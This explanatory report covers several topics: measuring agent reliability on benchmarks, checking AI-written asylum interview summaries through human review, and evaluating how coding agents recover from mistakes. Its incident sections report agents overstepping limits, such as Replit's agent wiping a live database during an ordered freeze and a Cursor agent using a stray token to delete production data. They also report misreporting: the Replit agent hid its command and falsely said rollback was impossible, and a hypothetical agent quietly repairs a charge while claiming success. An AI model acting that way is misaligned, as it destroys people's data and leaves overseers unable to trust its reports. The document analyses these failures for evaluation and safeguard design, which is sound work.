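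Discrimination, measured by AUROC, did not improve consistently. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on the airline tasks but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80%, has an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. If an airline had staff review the 20% of cases in which that agent was least confident, they would find little more than 20% of its errors.

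### Broken rules and their severity

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of violations

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and only the worst violation in each run counts. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.60, so it scored 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.96. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, with an average severity of 0.70, and scored 0.55.

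Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models. The judge also looked for changes the customer had not authorised, skipped identity checks and exceptions made under pressure. A different judge model graded policy compliance poorly in Im's study, so this judge's verdicts are doubtful in individual cases. The drop from 64% to 6.4% is probably too large to be the judge's error, but the difference between GPT-5.5's 6.4% and the 5.1% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* appears to amount to one run.

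Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. They treat it as a hard constraint, much like the hard gates in Singapore's guidance. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can hide them too. An agent that wrongly cancels one booking in 100 tasks, at a severity of 1, scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a trivial slip in four tasks out of 100. A firm therefore also needs to read the worst cases.

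### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. These figures are averages over the two benchmarks:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 47% | 71% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
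| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The consistency scores support this well, since GPT-5.5 is no more consistent than a small model from two years earlier.

The overall reliability score is harder to interpret because it had much less room to rise than accuracy did. Claude 3 Haiku started at 0.69 despite failing five tasks in six. GPT-5.5 closed 65% of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 100%, and about half of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's reliability score and 1. Reliability did lag accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw numbers.

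Almost all of the rise in reliability came from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. If an agent had always claimed 90% confidence, its predictability score would have risen from 0.32 to 0.76 between the first and last columns. A firm that wants to know whether an agent has become more dependable should therefore look at the separate scores rather than the overall one.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still had no models newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may be more consistent, but the study has not tested them.

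### Why identical requests give different results

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and the results still varied.

One cause is rounding. Computers store most decimals approximately, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A supplier's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of its additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking. A different token may then lead the agent to run a different search, read a different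 page and reach a different decision.

Some causes of inconsistency lie outside this arithmetic. Suppliers do not let users set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the researchers ran those models at the default settings. GAIA tasks use the live web, where pages change. On the airline tasks, the simulated customer may phrase its replies differently each time, so some of the measured inconsistency may come from the customer rather than the agent.

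A firm can control some of this. It can record the exact model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, and every tool call and its result. It can restore the test database before each run and replay saved tool results instead of calling live systems. A fixed seed (the number that starts a random sequence) will reproduce the firm's own random choices, such as which tool calls fail in a test. If the firm runs a downloadable model on its own hardware, it can also fix the order of the additions, though this usually slows the model somewhat.

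A firm cannot recreate the other traffic on a supplier's servers, and it may not be able to go back to an old model once the supplier has changed or withdrawn it. With a complete log, the firm can still see what the agent did when it paid a wrong refund, even if the firm can never reproduce the error.

This affects how a firm should check a repair. Suppose an agent wrongly pays a certain refund in 10% of runs. An engineer who repeats the request ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no error, and could easily conclude that the problem has gone. The engineer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The firm should therefore repeat a failed request many times before and after a repair, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

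### Would better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with equal accuracy can behave very differently until they are perfect. They are answering the possible objection that better models will solve the reliability problem, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent.

The consistency formula limits how large such differences can be. For an agent with accuracy a, outcome consistency over many runs is at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The objection is therefore weak for the agents in this study but gets stronger as accuracy rises. It never applies fully to safety, because even at 99% accuracy the remaining failures could be anything from misspelt names to cancelled bookings.

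In the study, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suspect this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task.

### When variation is useful

Variation is sometimes useful. A person who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones, and an agent that can try another route may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that firms leave out the measures that conflict with their purpose.

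For refunds, the distinction between results and steps matters more. Two customers with identical tickets should get the same decision, but it rarely matters whether the agent looks up the flight or the customer first. The airline would learn more from checking that each required step happened before the payment than from a trajectory score, which penalises harmless differences as well as dangerous ones.

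### Two benchmarks and one way of building each agent

The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. GPT-5.5 ranks second of 15 for reliability on the airline tasks but eighth on GAIA, so its rank on one benchmark would not have predicted its rank on the other. The 26 airline tasks are also too few to distinguish between models with similar scores.

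The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, which may be a bigger limitation. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 33% with the scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA, 42% with another, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading. These scores measure accuracy, but a scaffold that changes accuracy so much could easily change consistency too. A firm should treat the study's scores as results for particular agents, and measure its own agents.

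Test software also needs checking. The Princeton team found that the scaffold for the GAIA benchmark let agents open a file containing the correct answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths and look up answers on websites that had copied the test. It also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

### More autonomy, higher requirements

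Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant is merely annoying when a person reviews it, but when an agent acts alone, its mistakes take effect immediately. They cite OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that made a purchase in 2025 without the required user confirmation.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 90% right. If it only drafts decisions and staff catch 80 of the 100 errors, 20 reach customers. If it pays refunds itself, all 100 do. The agent would need to be 98% accurate for the airline to let it pay refunds itself without more errors reaching customers.

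Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deployment, but proposes no numbers. An airline would have to work these out from its own costs, as with the threshold for passing a question to staff. The case for lower requirements on a supervised agent depends on how many errors the supervisors catch, and the study did not test human reviewers. If staff in the refund example caught only 20 of the 100 errors, their review would have the same effect as raising the agent's accuracy from 90% to 92%.

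## The Home Office asylum summaries: whether human reviewers can catch and override errors

At the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, a language model summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. If a summary leaves out an account of torture and the caseworker doesn't notice, the ministry may send the claimant back to the people responsible.

### Two tools and the official position

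The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chatbot that finds and summarises Home Office notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Both run on GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

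The government says that a person makes every decision. In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office stops inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In the written reply, *Asylum* (Home Office, 2026), the minister Alex Norris said that ACS is only an aid and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris also mentioned regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, but no check on a summary before a caseworker sees it, so the main protection against a bad summary is the caseworker who reads it.

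### The pilots of 2024

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had each tool with others who did not.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
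| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The ministry chose offices that were available, and caseworkers logged their own cases. The evaluation does not mention random assignment, so some of the time difference may come from who was in each group.

Technical specialists read every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The evaluation does not separate false statements from omissions, which are harder to notice because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

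The pilot did not test whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary, because they saw only summaries that a specialist had already passed. The Home Office did find similar quality in a sample of decisions made with and without ACS, and concluded that the tool had not affected decisions. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but they could not have reported any errors they had missed.

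The quality check was also too small to find a modest effect. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions sampled. Even if the ministry had checked all 429 logged cases and found about half of the decisions satisfactory, a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups could have been due to chance.

The evaluation reports that 23% of ACS users were not fully confident in the summaries. That matches six of the 26 people whose survey answers the ministry used, so the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 42%. Only 42% thought the summary gave the right amount of information. For APS, users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident it represented the policy notes accurately. These are users' impressions, and the evaluation reports no expert marking of the answers.

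### Whether the 23 minutes allow for the removed summaries

The evaluation does not say whether the ministry calculated the ACS time saving before or after taking out the rejected summaries. The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, so caseworkers without the tool spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript and those with it about 49. If the 49 minutes cover only cases with a usable summary, the average saving over all cases was

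0.91 × 23 ≈ 21 minutes

If the 49 minutes already include the rejected cases, the saving was the full 23 minutes. The difference is small. The time specialists spent checking summaries could matter much more, and the evaluation doesn't say whether the ministry counted that either. A specialist looking for omissions has to read the transcript, and if this took more than about 21 minutes per summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. The ministry no longer has specialists check every summary, which saves their time but lets the faulty summaries through to caseworkers.

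Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that caseworkers saved the 23 minutes on reviewing transcripts, even though ministers say caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only insofar as the summary replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the case, because someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read the transcript faster, and caseworkers did describe the summary as a refresher. But we can't tell from the time logs whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages.

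The pilot version of ACS also made checking slow. Its summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. At Changi General Hospital, SoftServe recommended showing the source text next to each fact for this reason.

### What specialists found after the rollout

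The ministry gave APS to all caseworkers in July 2025, and ACS went into use on 27 April 2026. Open Rights Group investigated the tools for six months with the help of two MPs, who began tabling questions in March 2026. Its report relies on parliamentary answers, freedom of information responses and letters from two ministers, Norris in June and Norris's successor, Anna Turley, in August.

Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, which covered 56. Of these, 30 failed, about 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group considers both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

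The 22% has a margin of error of about six points, so it is clearly above 9%. The 15% has a margin of about five points, so that comparison is much closer. Both margins assume the specialists chose the summaries at random.

The pilot and the live checks also used different standards. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. In the live checks, a summary fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting to know the case, or scores its factual consistency at 2 or below. The specialist separately scores relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A consistent summary that omitted a claimant's arrest could therefore pass if the specialist still found it helpful. An accurate summary can also fail because the specialist finds it unhelpful.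 Nothing in the figures suggests that ACS improved after the pilot, but the different standards make it hard to say how much worse it got.

The group's best-known figure, that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, is an estimate. The ministry has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced, so the estimate is based on an assumed total of about 70,000, from an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months. ACS was running for only about three of those months, which would raise the share to 0.4%.

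A random sample of 203 summaries measures the overall failure rate about equally well whether the total is 10,000 or 70,000, so checking a small share is not a problem in itself. But specialists checked every summary in the pilot, and by this estimate more than 99% now reach caseworkers unchecked.

Small groups of claimants need extra checks, as rare topics do on GOV.UK Chat, because a nationality with 5% of claims would account for only about ten of the 203 summaries. The ministry could add these checks to a weekly random sample that tracks the overall failure rate. Specialists would need to compare each summary with the transcript and fail it if it left out something important. The sample also has to be large enough to detect a change quickly. At the current rate of about 15 checks a week, a doubling of the failure rate from 10% to 20% would add only one or two failures a week, which could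 easily be mistaken for random variation.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If ACS had produced only 10,000 summaries and 9% were faulty, caseworkers would have reported fewer than one in 100 of the faulty ones. They may have noticed the others, but a caseworker who spots an error can ignore the summary and carry on without reporting it, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often ACS makes errors.

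### The government's answers

The specialists' sampling is a limited form of quality assurance for ACS summaries, so Open Rights Group's claim that there is none is an overstatement. According to Illingworth, the ministry's mandatory monthly check does not cover the summaries. That check, which both ministers cited in their letters, assesses whether the caseworker considered all the evidence.

The position on APS is worse. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. The ministry has also declined to plan an independent audit, saying the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a poor reason to delay an audit when every caseworker already has the tools.

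Turley's letter also confirmed that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims. Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, so the people most likely to notice that an important fact is missing cannot check it.

Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. Since April 2026 the average monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has risen by 29%. These figures are weak evidence against ACS, because staffing and the mix of cases may have changed too. They do show that saving 23 minutes at one step does not necessarily speed up the whole process.

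### The conditions in which caseworkers check

Whether caseworkers have time to question a summary depends partly on their workload. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes conditions in the second half of 2025, before the ACS rollout. Of 252 caseworkers who answered questions about their targets, 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level, and 84% said that senior managers prioritised quantity of output. Those who left the role typically did so after about 11 months, so many caseworkers had little experience to help them notice that something was missing.

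A caseworker who is behind on targets has an obvious reason to skim a 50-page transcript after reading a summary, though none of this proves that caseworkers overlook ACS errors. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, says that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify AI output against the source. This is compatible with Norris's statement that they must read all the evidence, because a caseworker can read both the transcript and the summary without comparing them.

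Tuckett's findings also suggest that unaided caseworkers are not a reliable standard. Inspectors calculated from the ministry's quality scores that 54% of routinely sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%, while the ministry's analysis for the same period gave 62%. A summary that highlights the main facts might improve hurried decisions, even if it is occasionally wrong. A fair test would compare decisions made with and without ACS under the same workload, and specialists would not remove bad summaries beforehand.

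### Measuring human override

The most direct way to measure override is to plant known errors and see what reviewers do. The ministry could take closed cases, so that nobody's claim is at stake, and prepare summaries that specialists have verified against the transcripts. It would then alter some of them, for example by removing an arrest or changing a date, and give the whole set to caseworkers with their usual workload. The test should record:

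- the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch
- the share of good summaries that they wrongly change
- the time they have for each case
- whether they can see the transcript, and whether the summary links to the relevant passage

Caseworkers do not have to edit an ACS summary when they notice an error, so the Home Office should judge whether they catch errors by checking the facts they rely on in their decisions. A caseworker catches an error by using the transcript's version of the fact instead of the summary's, and makes a false correction by replacing a true fact in the summary with a wrong one.

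Let e be the share of summaries with an error, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch and repair, and f the share of good summaries that they spoil. The share that is still wrong after review is

remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The pilot's removal rate gives e = 9%. Nobody has published d or f for ACS, so the values here are purely illustrative. With d = 60% and f = 2%, the remaining error is

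0.09 × 0.40 + 0.91 × 0.02 = 0.036 + 0.018 = 5.4%

Out of 1,000 summaries, 90 start with an error. Caseworkers correct 54 of these and miss 36, but they also introduce errors into 18 that were correct, so 54 summaries are wrong after review. Review therefore reduces the number of faulty summaries by 40%, although caseworkers correct 60% of those that start with an error.

The next table keeps f at 2% and adds the 22% failure rate from the live checks as a second starting point.

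| Share of errors caught | Remaining error if e = 9% | Remaining error if e = 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

At a starting error rate of 9%, caseworkers who catch only 20% of errors spoil about as many summaries as they repair, so review leaves the number of errors roughly unchanged. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if ed > (1 − e)f, where e is the starting error rate, d is the share of errors that caseworkers catch and f is the share of correct summaries that they spoil. If a better model cut the error rate to 1%, caseworkers with the same f would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every existing error, because they would spoil about 2% of the summaries. Review might still be worthwhile if it caught the omitted arrests and its false corrections were mostly trivial, so the ministry should count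 serious errors separately.

A test needs about 92 planted errors to measure a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points. Keeping the error rate at a realistic 9% would require about 1,000 summaries. If half of the summaries contained errors, caseworkers would soon become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. Including links to the transcript in half of the summaries would also show whether links help caseworkers catch more errors.

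### An experiment on over-reliance

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice to doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received the model's original advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

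Doctors given the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 21. The altered advice lowered scores even though the doctors had been trained and were free to ignore it. The Home Office relies on the same two safeguards, so errors in its summaries may also mislead reviewers.

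The experiment was small and used written cases instead of real patients. It had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. Its scores do not give a value of d for asylum caseworkers, who do a quite different task and can consult the full transcript.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that help authorities examine asylum applications. It does not govern the Home Office's use of ACS and APS, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU and the ministry uses the tools to decide asylum claims made in the UK.

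Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
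- intervene in its operation or stop it

A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Johari (2026) reports that EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 7 May to defer them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so an authority could provide training and an override button without knowing how many errors its staff miss. An EU country with a tool like ACS might also argue that Article 14 does not apply to the tool, because the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, provided they pose no significant risk of harm and do not materially influence the decision. A planted-error test could measure whether a summary materially influences decisions by comparing how caseworkers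 decide the same claim with a sound summary and with a faulty one.

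## The Replit database deletion: how an agent behaves after it has made a mistake

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then gave its user false information about recovering the data. An asylum caseworker can reject a faulty summary before deciding a claim, but an agent with access to a company's database may cause damage before anyone sees what it is doing. An evaluation therefore also has to cover how the agent behaves after a mistake.

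### The deletion and the agent's explanation

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He had spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to freeze the project, with the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces posts from both sides. The agent still ran "npm run db:push", a command that normally updates a database's structure, and wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

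At first the agent did not mention the command. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, it told Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since his last login. It later admitted running the command without permission, saying it had "panicked".

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database because every version was gone. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin reported that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. He did not say how many records it restored.

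Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack notes that he did not publish all his prompts, so outsiders cannot check the full sequence. Lemkin's own company, SaaStr, accuses the agent of trying to hide the deletion, and the "appears empty" message fits that accusation. Lemkin also complained about fake data and false test results, but these are a separate problem because The Register reports that they came before the deletion.

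### The error, the false account and the missing barriers

Running the command during a freeze was a failure of policy adherence. The false statement about rollback was a separate failure, and would have been just as harmful even if Lemkin had approved the command. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent did not have access to the right internal documentation. That explains why it didn't know the answer, but not why it gave a confident one. If it had said that it didn't know, Lemkin might have looked in Replit's quick-start guide, which described a rollback that covered database changes.

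The word "panicked" explains very little. A language model asked to explain its own action writes a plausible reason, which may not be the real cause, just as it can cite a source it didn't use for its answer. An investigator needs the log of commands and results to find the cause.

The platform also lacked safeguards that would have limited the damage. SaaStr lists three: the development and live versions of the app shared one database, nothing could enforce a freeze, and users had no mode for discussing plans with the agent that prevented it from making changes. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only test records.

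The Stack puts much of the blame on Lemkin, who had not read the guide and whose "production" system was a project he had built in days. He could have been more careful, but Replit was advertising to people with no coding skills, who are the least likely to know when an agent is wrong about backups.

On 20 July, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit had begun to separate development and live databases automatically. He also promised a planning-only mode, a fix to make the agent search Replit's documentation, a refund for Lemkin and a review of the incident. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, since a user who left that mode would again depend on the agent obeying instructions.

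### PocketOS, April 2026

A similar incident happened at PocketOS, which did have a separate test environment. The company makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

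The agent searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the live database in nine seconds with one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This answer was more candid than the first message Lemkin received. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of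 the data.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides disagree about the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab lists tokens with narrower access and accepts only that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups. Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere for disasters.

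PocketOS could not have relied on this outcome. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Deletions through Railway's website already had a 48-hour grace period. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended that grace period to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

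### Five stages of recovery

An incident report describes only one recovery. To learn how its agent usually behaves after a mistake, an organisation can divide recovery into stages and measure the agent's performance at each stage across many errors.

| Stage | What the agent should do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Recognise that an action had the wrong effect | Errors detected / all errors |
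| Stop | Make no more changes until a person or a rule allows it | Number of unapproved changes after the error |
| Report truthfully | Describe the damage, including what it does not know | False claims of success / all reports |
| Restore | Put the data right, or help a person do so | Affected items restored / all affected items |
| Escalate | Tell someone who can act | Time from the error to the alert |

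The second measure should count changes but not look-ups, because an agent often has to read records to find out what it has done.

The third would have missed the Replit agent's most harmful statement, a false claim that recovery had *failed*. A tester should therefore also compare the agent's reports with the log and the data, and count any false claims that something is impossible.

Evaluations should report how long recovery took as well as the share of state restored. PocketOS eventually got everything back, which would score 100%, but too late for the Saturday customers.

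### A charge to the wrong account

Suppose an airline's refund agent also collects change fees, and it charges one customer's $60 fee to another customer with a similar name. This creates four problems: the second customer has paid $60 they didn't owe, their booking shows a fee that doesn't belong there, the first customer's fee is still unpaid, and the second customer has received a receipt containing the first customer's travel details.

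The tester saves the system's state at this point and starts every run from there, so that each version of the agent faces the same error. The next tool result shows the name on the charged card, which gives the agent a fair chance to notice the error. The prompt contains no hint that anything is wrong.

In one possible response, the agent spots the name and tries to repair the damage quietly. It charges the right customer, sends the stranger a $60 voucher and removes the fee from the stranger's booking. It then tells the customer that the payment went through without problems. The airline learns of the mistake three days later, when the stranger complains.

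In another, the agent stops and alerts an employee within a minute. It gives the transaction number and explains that it charged the wrong card and does not know whether anyone has opened the receipt. With the employee's approval, it reverses the charge, corrects the booking and collects the fee from the right customer.

| | Quiet repair | Stop and report |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | Yes | Yes |
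| Unapproved changes afterwards | 3 | 0 |
| False claims of success | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Items restored | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Time until a person was told | 3 days | 1 minute |

Neither response can unsend the receipt. If the quiet agent had reversed the charge instead of sending a voucher, it too would have restored three items out of four. A test that compared only the final records would then have given both responses the same score, even though the quiet agent's airline would still not have known that it had sent one customer's travel details to another.

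As with the planted errors in asylum summaries, the test should include correct cases. Otherwise, an agent that reports every charge as a mistake will have a perfect detection rate.

An airline that does not want staff to approve every correction could let the agent reverse a charge without approval, as long as the reversal affects only the transaction the agent has just made and the agent still reports it. Abdelwahab warns that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, which is a good reason to keep that permission narrow.

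### Recovering from a failed call is easier

The best evidence that recovery separates good agents from poor ones comes from the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), an office-work benchmark that Roig had earlier used to test 35 model configurations. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 logs by hand, from three models that each attempted ten tasks 30 times. The tasks involved creating folders, copying lines from long files, calculating figures from spreadsheets and querying databases. An agent had at most 20 turns.

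| Model | Developer | Size (parameters) | Score on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | IBM | 32 billion | 58.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400 billion | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 92.2% |

Roig concludes that DeepSeek V3.1 performed better because it consistently recognised and corrected its errors, not because it avoided them. When it tried to create a file in a folder that didn't exist, it read the error message, created the folder and carried on. In one run, Granite left out a closing bracket in its first request and failed to correct it in 19 further attempts. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture as V3.1 but scored only 59.4%.

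The conclusion is a judgement from reading the logs rather than a calculated recovery rate, and some of Roig's own counts are evidence against it. On one database task, DeepSeek inspected the tables before writing a query and succeeded in all 30 runs. Granite guessed the table names and succeeded in only 13 runs, after correcting its guesses. On a spreadsheet task, DeepSeek wrote a program to do the arithmetic and succeeded every time, while Granite estimated the answers by eye and never succeeded. In both tasks, DeepSeek gained more from starting with the right method than from recovering well. The logs clearly show that recovery matters, but they do not establish that it predicts success better than being right first time.

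Newer models rarely get stuck on faulty tools, and the agents in Princeton's study kept about 97% of their accuracy when some calls failed. This does not show that they would have handled the PocketOS deletion well. A failed call usually returns an error and leaves the data unchanged, so the agent can detect the problem and try again. The request that deleted PocketOS's database worked as Railway had designed it to, and trying again would not have helped. The agent would have had to detect that a successful command had done harm, then find a different action to reverse it.

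KAMI also includes tasks where a mistake produces no error message, and DeepSeek did much worse on them. One task required six numbers, sometimes about a company that was not in the database, for which the right answer was zero. DeepSeek sometimes substituted a company with a similar name and reported that company's numbers. It passed 14 of the 30 runs that Roig read. Across eight sets of 30 runs, its average success rate rose from 53% to 88% when the instructions included inspecting the tables first and answering zero for a missing company.

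Even retrying can do damage. If a payment request times out, the payment may have gone through, and a second request may charge the customer twice. A payment system can prevent this by giving each charge a unique reference and ignoring requests that repeat one. A fault test should therefore include some calls that succeed but return an error, and count duplicate charges as well as completed tasks.

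### Safeguards around the agent

An agent cannot restore data that no longer exists anywhere, so recovery depends partly on the surrounding system. In both incidents, safeguards existed, but either they did not cover the route the agent took or the user did not know about them.

| Safeguard | What happened | How to test it with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live environments | Replit's agent worked on the live database; PocketOS's agent left the test environment with a token it found | Leave a token for a dummy live system in a file and see whether the agent can use it |
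| Reversible actions | Railway delayed deletions through its website but not through its API | Have the agent delete dummy data by every available route, then try to undo each deletion |
| Backups | Crane could not find PocketOS's recent backups; Replit's agent denied that recovery was possible | Restore a deleted copy, count the records and time it; ask the agent how to do the same |
| Approval steps | Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction; Railway's API did not ask for confirmation | Order a deletion and check that the agent cannot approve it itself |

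Testing these safeguards without the agent could give a false sense of security. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes tests for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If Cooper meant those tests, they covered a safer way of making changes than the one Cursor's agent used.

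Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend restricting an agent like "an untrusted service account", with permissions and checks that it cannot waive. A new token or tool is also a reason to test the agent again, because it can change how much damage the agent could do even when the model stays the same.

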